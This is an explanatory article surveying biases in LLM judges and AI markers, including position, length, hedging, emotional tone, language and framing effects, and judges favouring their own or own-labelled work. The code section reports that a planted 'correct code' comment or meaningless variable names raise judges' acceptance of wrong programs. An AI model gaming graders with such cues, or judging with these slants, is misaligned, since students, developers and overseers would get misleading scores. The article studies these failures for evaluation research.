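# Hidden tone and framing bias in AI evaluators and automated graders

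## What is an AI evaluator, and what counts as bias in one?

An AI evaluator is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given) used to score, rank, classify or comment on other text. An evaluator that assesses the output of AI systems is called an LLM judge, and one that assesses student work is called an AI marker.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when human evaluation appeared in 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the judge against human ratings.

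### How a language model becomes an evaluator

Usually a prompt is enough. Here is an invented one for a school science quiz:

> You are marking a science quiz. The question was "Why does the Earth have seasons?" Give 0 to 4 points: 2 for naming the tilt of the Earth's axis, and 2 for explaining how the tilt changes the sunlight each hemisphere receives. Explain your mark in one sentence, then write the score. The student answered, "I think it's because the Earth's axis is tilted, so the half leaning towards the Sun probably gets stronger light and longer days."

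The model might reply: "The answer identifies the tilt, but the account of sunlight needs development. Score: 3."

The prompt contains instructions, a rubric (the written criteria) and the text to be judged. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a documentation scheme for LLM judges, adds some optional parts, such as a role for the model to play and a reference answer. The reply contains a verdict (here, the 3) and a rationale (the sentence before it). Ordinary software then searches the reply for the score and records it. The rationale may go to the student as feedback, or it may not be sent to anyone.

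A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. This process doesn't separate the rubric from the rest of the prompt, so the student's "I think" can affect the score as easily as the student's mention of the tilt of the axis. If the model writes a rationale before the score, the score depends on that too.

Developers set up evaluators in different ways. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, averaged the marks from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, instead of using a written score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, mainly sent their judges one criterion at a time to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others.

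### Pointwise and pairwise evaluation

The quiz prompt is a pointwise evaluation, in which the model judges one text on its own. In a pairwise evaluation, the model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, often with the option to declare a tie.

The second answer gives the model something to compare the first against, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) attributes better agreement with human raters to the pairwise format. Pairwise comparison takes more computation, since ten systems make 45 pairs for every question, and the order in which the two answers appear affects the judgment. The two formats can also contradict each other. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that an answer that scores 5 on its own may lose a direct comparison to one that scored 4.

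Comparing answers in pairs magnifies small differences between them. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when they scored each answer separately. On another set, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scoring produced ties 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise comparison produced them at most 7.3% of the time. Separate scoring is probably more robust partly because it is coarser, and a scale that gives nearly every answer the same mark also hides differences that matter.

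The choice of format depends on the job. Developers comparing chatbots often use pairs. Training can use either format. Preferences between answers are used to build a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer, and its scores are then used to train other models. Rao and Callison-Burch note that rubric verdicts now serve as training rewards directly. Student marking needs an absolute score, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) groups it with reward modelling for that reason. In moderation, the verdict is typically a yes or no on whether a text is harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that automated moderation tools have a record of bias against Black and queer online communities. Auditors use evaluators to rate the slant of other systems, as in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), where a judge gives each answer a bias score.

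### The 2023 origin

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using one model to grade another, though others had already tried it. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, on which 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes between chatbot answers. On the first part of each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with these human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim of "over 80%" agreement comes from these figures, which exclude ties and votes that GPT-4 reversed when the two answers swapped places. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time.

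In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues named three possible biases in AI judges, towards an answer's position, its length, and the judge's own writing. Their prompt told the judge to be impartial and to disregard the order and length of the answers. Even so, when the order of two very similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 23.8%. To test for length bias, the researchers padded each of 23 answers with a reworded copy of its own numbered list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the data were too limited to establish whether the models preferred their own writing.

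These models have since been replaced, and some biases have changed more than others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found almost no length effect under a single pairwise prompt. Position bias ranged from negligible in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to severe in Qwen 3 8B.

### Bias, noise, error and legitimate criteria

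An evaluator has a hidden bias when something outside the stated criteria systematically affects its verdicts and the evaluator does not disclose that effect. Many bad verdicts do not result from hidden bias.

Some scoring errors are noise, which varies randomly between runs. The same quiz prompt may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same pairs of good answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Repeating the comparison reduces this noise. On average, a majority vote over 11 runs was enough to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't remove bias, but it does allow the bias to be measured more precisely. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across runs (0.992, where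 1 is perfect), yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

The share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places is easy to confuse with the net lean, which is how far one position's win rate is from one half. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. Norman and colleagues measured the net lean and put the same model's position bias at only 0.020. The test sets differ, but even on the same set these figures need not conflict, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net lean.

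Other verdicts are errors. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, including a problem it could solve when asked separately. Such errors become a bias when they affect one kind of text more than others. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case in a team of AI agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but the judge's task was to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged agents that merely reported a teammate's mistake. This mismatch was correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of adding random noise.

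Harshness is a separate issue. On six of the seven graded test sets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, every LLM judge scored work lower on average than human raters had. If a judge is equally harsh on all work, it hurts anyone who must reach a fixed pass mark but doesn't change the ranking.

Some features ought to count under one criterion but not another. Warmth may be a fair criterion for a condolence letter, but not for a proof. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdict as a function of both the text and the criterion. Rewriting a passage in a neutral register should not change the verdict if the criterion is whether the claims fit the evidence, but should change it if the criterion is tone. A valid evaluator must therefore ignore edits that don't bear on the criterion and respond to edits that do. The second requirement gets far less attention,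 although an evaluator that gives every text the same mark would pass any test of bias. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on both requirements. At a setting where the judges ignored about 95% of irrelevant edits, they responded to only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

Real rubrics are often less clear than this. Under the MT-Bench prompt, the judge is supposed to reward detail, among other qualities, but ignore length, even though longer answers usually contain more detail. Preferring a longer answer is a bias only if the extra words add nothing, which is why the 2023 test padded answers with reworded copies of text they already contained.

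### Four places where bias can enter

The first is the text being judged. In the quiz answer, that means hedges such as "I think" and "probably", as well as spelling, length and layout. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that surface noise in a passage led judges to report prejudice where there was none.

How a question is asked can also introduce bias. A teacher could ask an AI grader to score an answer, to say whether it is correct, or to say whether it is wrong, and equivalent wordings do not always produce equivalent verdicts.

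An AI evaluator's input often includes more than the text and the question, such as the student's name, a previous marker's score, or a few examples of earlier verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of yes and no verdicts in such examples. A skew towards yes pushed one judge's acceptance rate as much as 29.5 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards no left it in line with that consensus.

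The last place bias can appear is the evaluator's own words. Once the model has written "needs development", it is less likely to give a score of 4, and the student sees the phrase whatever the score. The evaluator's explanation may also omit what influenced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a standard called cue invariance, which requires the verdict and explanation to stay the same when only the labels on the texts change.

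### The minimal pair

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers build a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in that feature. In the quiz example, deleting the student's hedges changes the answer to "It's because the Earth's axis is tilted, so the half leaning towards the Sun gets stronger light and longer days." Both versions cover the tilt and the sunlight, which the rubric gives points for. If the hedged version gets 3 and the unhedged one gets 4, and the gap persists over many pairs, the hedging is lowering the score. A teacher who saw only the rationale, with its remark about development, would have no reason to suspect this.

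In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the method. A second model rewrites an answer, or adds something to the instructions, without changing whether the answer is correct, and the researchers compare the evaluator's verdicts before and after. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. This rate doesn't show which kind of answer the evaluator favors, so measuring the direction of a bias requires a signed score. If assertive answers win 60% of evenly matched pairs, hedged answers win 30% and the rest are ties, the score is 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30.

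Two texts that differ only in the feature being tested are hard to make. Zheng and colleagues thought a controlled test of self-preference difficult because it is hard to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Removing a hedge such as "probably" changes what a sentence claims, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a change of substance when the criterion is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A judge that departs from its own majority verdict in 13.6% of identical runs will also change some verdicts in any pair test, so the unaltered text needs to be rerun too.

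### Why high agreement can hide a leaning

Developers who replace human ratings with model ratings typically justify this only with agreement figures, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). But an agreement figure doesn't show the direction of the disagreements it counts.

Suppose people compare a confident-sounding chatbot with a plainer one 1,000 times and prefer each one 500 times. A judge agrees with them in 850 cases. If its other 150 verdicts split evenly between the chatbots, the result is still a draw. If 120 of them favor the confident chatbot and 30 favor the plainer one, the confident chatbot wins 590 to 410, even though agreement is still 85%. Something similar appears in real data. Qwen 3 8B had the worst positional bias in Norman and colleagues' study, but it still matched human votes on MT-Bench 81.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the best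 of the 21 judges.

The headline percentage also overstates agreement. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found when they counted ties. Kappa is less misleading, but it does not show the direction of the disagreements either.

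Easy cases also raise the average agreement rate. In the 2023 study, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for lopsided pairings. Bias can affect a verdict most when the answers are close in quality, which is also when people most want help. Sometimes there is no settled human answer to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. On nearly half of them, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the usual practice of taking the median hides that disagreement.

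People have leanings too. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that used only the surface form of the answers, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore reach much of its agreement with people by favouring the same kinds of presentation. A second judge is also a weak check on the first. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three current LLM judges on the items that Jev, a specialised judging model, had got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about half if their errors had been independent.

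## Do evaluators reward how an answer sounds or looks?

### Confidence

Some developers train chatbots to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. A judge that marks answers down for expressing doubt works against that training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of whether judges do this. Their benchmark, EMBER, starts from 2,000 chatbot answers to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o added either a hedge ("I'm not sure, but") or a strengthener ("very confidently") to each answer, and people checked that the result read naturally. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and had to mark the chatbot's answer correct or incorrect.

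Hedging lowered acceptance for four of the five judges. On 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain versions and 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama-3-8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while the larger Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points and GPT-4-turbo gained 2. Strengtheners, which express confidence, never raised acceptance of these answers and lowered it by up to 4.9 points.

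EMBER also has 823 pairwise items, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. Here even GPT-4-turbo was affected. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3% when only the right answer contained a hedge, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. The effect can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

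Hedging barely affected people marking 100 of the factual answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. A strict marker might take some of the stronger hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as a refusal to answer, yet the human markers mostly judged the answer itself.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same penalty in other languages. Their pilot had 80 items built from five questions, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). GPT-4o-mini, the only judge, accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) and 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%), a large gap but from very few answers.

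The researchers read through the errors and found that some Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They rewrote the templates in all four varieties, added automatic checks, and built a benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain from 320 questions. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, both written in assertive and hedged versions in all four varieties, for a total of 5,120 short answers. On this set the judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors came from one question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon". The new set has different questions as well as different wording, so the comparison with the pilot doesn't show how much of the original gap came from the templates.

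The same judge behaved very differently when it saw two answers together. It could pick the more correct one or declare a tie.

| The two answers | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the more assertive one, with a signed bias score of +0.997, almost the maximum. But a confident wrong answer beat a correct hedged one in only two of 1,280 comparisons, so the model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones in this test.

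The judge may have almost always preferred bare answers because its prompt contained a reference answer, and a bare answer looks more like a reference than one that begins "I think". Datta and Baitalik accept this explanation and describe their result as a preference about answer format in this kind of task, which may not extend to ordinary conversation. When both answers were wrong, neither matched the reference and the judge nearly always declared a tie, which fits the explanation. The study used one judge, one prompt and short factual answers, and no human raters made the same comparisons. It also doesn't overturn EMBER, which used other judges and often stronger hedges. Still, a chatbot that hedges would lose almost every comparison of this kind to an unhedged answer when both are correct, and the judge's near-perfect pointwise accuracy would not reveal this.

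### Emotional tone

CALM, an automated suite of bias tests by Ye and colleagues, includes a test of sentiment. GPT-4-Turbo wrote pairs of answers to maths and science questions, both reaching the right result but one clearer than the other. It then rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping the conclusion. The robustness rate is the share of a judge's verdicts that stay the same when one answer's tone is changed, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge sees the unaltered pair again. Claude 3.5 had a robustness rate of 0.660 and a consistency rate of 0.999, so about a third of its verdicts changed with the tone and almost none changed by chance. Across the six judges, all models available in 2024, robustness ranged from 0.651 to 0.804 and was highest for ChatGPT, one of the oldest. The judges tended to disfavour emotional answers,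 cheerful ones least and fearful ones most.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reran nine of CALM's twelve tests on fifteen newer judges, of which seven were LLM judges (two from 2024 and five from 2026) and eight were typed decision models. A typed decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns only a probability for each option. Most are language models retrained to do this. Jev, whose errors LLM judges tended to repeat, is a typed decision model. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much per verdict as the 2026 LLM judges, so they may soon do a lot of judging.

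Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the robustness rate from the consistency rate to measure how many verdicts a cue changes beyond those that a plain rerun changes. Two years of new models had not weakened the reaction to emotional tone, which changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts for the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the typed decision models, it changed 24 to 39. Position bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 LLM judges, changing 6 or fewer verdicts per 100.

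The researchers also separated the cases by which answer carried the cue. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer, with medians for the two groups of newer judges. It includes a test that added redundant padding to an answer.

| Judge | Before tone change | Tone on better answer | Tone on worse answer | Before padding | Padding on better answer | Padding on worse answer |
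|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 82 | 86 | 95 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 97 |
| Five LLM judges of 2026 | 97 | 30 | 99 | 97 | 85 | 98 |
| Eight typed decision models | 99 | 42 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 99 |

A judge that dislikes emotional language can only go wrong when the emotion is in the better answer. Emotion in the worse answer reinforces the correct verdict, so the judge looks robust. CALM's sentiment score averages both cases, so a robustness rate of 0.65 can combine a rate of about 0.3 when the better answer is emotional with almost 1 when the worse one is. The kind of emotion also mattered, as the median 2026 LLM judge kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer became cheerful but 20% when it became angry.

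Both answers in every pair are correct, and the "worse" one is worse in style, so the fall from 97% to 30% doesn't mean that judges chose falsehoods. One of the worse answers explains a sum about stationery and concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". One angry rewrite of a better answer opens, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judge's instructions list helpfulness among the criteria, and it isn't obvious that a rude answer should still beat a slangy one.

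In Lukassen and colleagues' sentiment test, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. Either some pairs are hard for any model, or some rewrites damaged the answer's clarity along with its tone. Human judgments of the same rewritten pairs could show which explanation is right, but nobody has collected them. Without them, the result shows that tone has a large effect on verdicts, but not how much of that effect is a mistake.

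### Length and layout

The old finding that judges prefer long answers no longer holds in general. The padding columns of the table show that padding an answer makes GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, but makes the 2026 LLM judges less likely to. GPT-6.1 Sol reacted most, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 75% when the better answer was padded. Every judge was told to ignore length, but that instruction evidently doesn't reliably prevent bias for or against longer answers.

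Whether this is an improvement depends on the job. Most readers would rather not read the same point twice, so a mild penalty for padding seems sensible. But the competing answer was meant to be less clear, and the padding led the median 2026 judge to choose that less clear answer in about one pair in eight.

Judges also differ in whether they have a length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026) compared four judges and found the bias in all but one, Skywork. Reward models have also favoured longer answers.

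Layout can matter just as much. Rich formatting has swayed both human and LLM judges, and in one comparison of five LLM judges it had a larger effect than either length or order.

### Code that looks correct

Code is a cleaner test than prose because a program either works or doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used programs submitted to a beginners' programming contest, whose results already showed which ones worked. The set covered 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program for each problem. They removed all the comments (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores) and asked LLM judges to reason step by step and then say whether each program did what the task required. Then they made changes that don't affect what a program does.

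The simplest change was to add a comment with the words "correct code" at the top. On Python programs, this raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 84.7% to 92.2% for correct programs and from 36.9% to 49.0% for incorrect ones. Its average accuracy on the two groups fell only slightly, from 73.9% to 71.6%. Llama-3.1-70B's average accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.7%, because without the comment it had rejected about half of the correct programs. Average accuracy can therefore hide this bias or make it look like an improvement.

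Other comments had the opposite effect and made models reject more correct programs. When comments misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. A comment implying that a beginner had written the code cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct JavaScript programs from 67.2% to 48.4%. Comments praising the author as an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect.

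Two of the changes made no claim about the program. Moon and colleagues replaced readable variable names with 24 random letters. In 80% of the cases tested, this made the judges more likely to accept a program. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code, the effect appeared once the random names had two letters and grew as they got longer. The researchers also inserted functions that the program never uses. Adding one had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct programs and from 36.5% to 53.4% for incorrect ones. The extra functions also make the program longer, so the judge may have been rewarding length as much as apparent sophistication.

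Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helped only partly. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average shift on incorrect programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. All the judges date from early 2025 or before, so current models may not react as strongly. But the larger models in the study were not reliably more robust than the smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not have solved the problem.

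### English and other languages

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tests whether the language of an answer affects an AI judge's verdict. Its test, Judge-LS, uses 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instructions better than the other. GPT-4.1 Mini translated every pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve all the mistakes. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged the pairs in each version.

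After translation, between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English ones. All four judges were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. Some of these changes are probably noise, since each comparison ran only once in each order, and a translation can blur the difference between two answers. Excluding 19 translations that an automatic check had flagged made little difference.

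Yin tested separately whether the judges favour English, since lower accuracy in Chinese doesn't show that they do. The test paired the better answer in English with its Chinese translation. The judges called a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of these comparisons. When they chose one, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of all comparisons and English in 2.6%.

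The result may not carry over to other judges or languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that when the question was in another language, some judges almost always preferred the English answer, while others' preferences depended on the language. A developer whose users write in several languages therefore has to test the judge on those languages.

### Self-preference

A judge could also favour its own writing style. Zheng and colleagues suspected this in 2023 but had too little data to establish it. Ye and colleagues divided the score a model gave its own answers by the score other models gave the same answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own work 9.4% higher than others did, and Qwen2 9.0% higher, while ChatGPT scored its own 16.6% lower. However, a judge that gives every model high scores would also appear to favour itself in this comparison.

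A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Later studies therefore looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse, according to an answer key or a panel of other models, and counted how often the judge voted for it anyway. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this method still overstates the bias, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to be bad at grading answers to it and may vote for a wrong answer even when another model wrote it.

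Their solution is a control. Take a question on which the judge gave a losing answer, and find another model's losing answer to it. Let s(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer over the winning one, and s(other) the probability that it votes for the other model's losing answer over the same winner. Then

self-preference = average of s(own) − s(other).

Most of Llama-3.1-8B's apparent favouritism towards its own answers was also present in the control. On one set of open-ended questions, it gave its own losing answers an average probability of 39.1%, which was 6.8 points above the control. Gemma-2-9B's average was 43.5%, which was 22.9 points above the control. For Qwen2.5-7B on a reading test, the average was below the control.

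Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference is smaller than earlier studies suggested, but it is real in some models. Most of the judges were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o generation.

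*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models make selections instead of composing text. When judges weren't told who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and harshness. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. So a judge can favour work labelled as its own even when it shows no preference for its own unlabelled work.

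Judges may still prefer familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly, including one study that adjusted for quality. It also cites work linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If predictability is the cause, a judge would favour any writing that resembles its own, and replacing it with another model from the same family would not remove the problem.

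### When style is a real merit

A reasonable objection to much of this evidence is that clarity and confidence can be real merits. An angry explanation is usually worse than a calm one, and a writer who knows the answer has little reason to hedge. If so, some of these judges are grading as a good human marker would.

The strength of the objection depends on what the judges were asked to assess. It is strong against the sentiment test, where the judges had to weigh helpfulness and both answers were correct. It is weak against EMBER's factual questions, where the judge had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the given answer was correct. It is weakest against the code study, because random 24-letter names make a program harder to read, so a judge that accepts more programs because of them can't be rewarding clarity.

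Confidence could still be a useful clue when the judge has no reference answer, if confident answers are right more often. But the judge should then reward confidence only when knowledge backs it, and should score a flat falsehood below a hedged one. Existing results lean the other way. When both answers were wrong in Datta and Baitalik's test, the assertive one won 116 times and the hedged one 30 times, though nearly all the other comparisons were ties. In EMBER, GPT-4o rejected 88.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged and 82.1% when they weren't. It also rejected more of the correct answers when they were hedged, so it penalized doubt whether or not the doubt was justified.

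A better test would use answers with a known chance of being right, some with hedges that match that chance and some with hedges that don't. A judge that rewards accurate confidence should prefer the matching version, even when it is more hesitant. To test tone, people would need to compare the same rewritten pairs as the judges, under the same instructions. Agreement between people and judges wouldn't be conclusive, because people can share the judges' biases. A more convincing test would give each version to different readers and measure how much they understood.

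## Does the wording of the question change the verdict?

People often decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. Psychologists call this the framing effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) explains that people in their work chose differently between equivalent options when the options were described as losses instead of gains. For example, "200 of 600 patients will live" and "400 of 600 patients will die" describe the same outcome, but the first sounds better.

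Language models respond to this kind of framing too. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) rewrote 1,000 real texts in a positive or negative light and compared the reactions of people and eleven models. All eleven models shifted in much the same way as people, with correlations of at least 0.52, and positive rewrites influenced both groups more than negative ones did.

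A consistent evaluator has to give opposite answers to "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?". This differs from Tversky and Kahneman's test, where the options stay the same under both descriptions and a consistent person makes the same choice twice. The toxicity questions also involve no gains or losses to weigh. An evaluator can fail because it misreads "non-toxic" or because it tends to say yes whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

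A question can also mislead by assuming an answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tests this with questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics that name either the right answer or a wrong one. It attributes the resulting errors to models reasoning from a false assumption. An evaluator may be misled in the same way when a user asks why an essay is weak instead of whether it is.

### Opposite questions, same answer

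In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLM judges pairs of opposite questions. Four of the judges were OpenAI models, six were from the Qwen 2.5 family and four were from the Llama 3 family. Each judge wrote a one-sentence rationale and then answered yes or no. One of the four tasks was to detect successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to help with something its developer prohibits. The table shortens the questions and shows the share of items on which a judge answered both questions the same way.

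| Task | Items | Question | Opposite question | GPT-5 | Average of 14 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? | 5.6% | 25% |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance that would enable the prohibited goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? | 10.7% | 25% |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? | 2.1% | 18% |
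| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? | 4.7% | 17% |

Call the share of items with two yeses Y and the share with two noes N. Then

inconsistency = Y + N

acquiescence = (Y − N) / 2.

Hwang and colleagues define acquiescence as the share of yes answers across both questions, minus one half. A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, so it scores 0 however many texts it considers toxic. A judge that always says yes scores +50 percentage points.

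Every judge contradicted itself on some items. The average contradiction rate across the four tasks ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Random answers would give a rate of 50%. The largest Llama and Qwen models had rates of 7% to 8%, but the improvement with size was uneven. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version. *DeFrame* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce framing effects, found a similarly uneven improvement with size in tests of social bias.

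Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge. When Hwang and colleagues ran it three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items. They didn't repeat this check for the other 13 judges.

All four Llama models leaned slightly towards yes, by at most 2.41 points, and all four OpenAI models leaned slightly towards no, by at most 1.38. Llama 3.2 1B's lean was only +0.19 because its many double yeses and double noes almost cancelled out. Even when a judge's lean is small, most of its contradictions can go in the same direction. GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 4.7% of items when tasks are weighted by their number of items, and its score of −1.38 implies double noes on roughly 3.7% of items and double yeses on roughly 1%. The Qwen models ranged from −18.22 to +2.19, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict its lean.

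A judge that leans towards answering "no" lets more borderline posts through when a moderation system asks whether a post is toxic, and blocks more when the system asks whether it is non-toxic.

### Were the questions really opposites?

The grammar and toxicity pairs are close to strict opposites. "Not truthful" literally negates "truthful", but in ordinary English it can also suggest lying.

The jailbreak questions are looser opposites. One asks whether the response provided concrete guidance, and the other asks whether it avoided doing so. A response with one vague tip arguably did neither, since the tip is too vague to enable the goal but still offers some guidance. A judge could therefore answer no to both questions without contradicting itself. This was one of the two tasks in which judges leaned towards no.

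This gap can't justify answering yes to both questions, as GPT-5 did for a response about a violent video game. It judged that the response provided concrete guidance, because the response listed specific design elements, and also that it avoided such guidance, because the description was only general. For a response about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered no to both questions. Those answers may be compatible, but its explanations conflict, because it called the response too vague under one question and too specific under the other.

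Leaving out the jailbreak task lowers GPT-5's average from 5.8% to 4.1% and GPT-5-mini's from 5.7% to 5.4%. So the main finding still holds, although the two best judges switch places in the ranking.

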